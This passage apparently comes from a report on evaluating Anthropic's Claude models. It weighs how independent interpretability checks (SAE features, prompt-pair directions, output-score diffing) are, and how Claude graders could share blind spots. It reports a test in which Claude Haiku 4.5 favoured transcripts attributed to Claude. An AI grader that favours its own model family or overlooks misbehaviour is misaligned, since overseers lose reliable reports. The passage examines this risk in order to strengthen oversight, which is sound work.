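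The top two rows would both fail if the SAE's labels were wrong. The prompt pairs don't need an SAE, but they aren't a completely separate check, because the researchers chose some of the SAE features for their similarity to the prompt-pair directions. This made the two kinds of direction more likely to agree. The bottom row is the most independent because it doesn't use the newer model's activations. The researchers took the difference between the two models' output scores and added it to the newer model's scores again.

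Different methods can also use the same judge. In the system cards and in the research on natural language autoencoders, Claude models grade many of the transcripts, and another Claude model often writes the scenarios or runs the audit. If these models overlook the same kind of misbehaviour, a behavioural test and a steering experiment may both miss it for the same reason.

Anthropic tested whether models favour Claude when grading by giving them a set of transcripts and telling them that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts that it was told came from Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to cause serious error when the Opus models grade, but the test would not reveal kinds of misbehaviour that they overlook in every model's transcripts.
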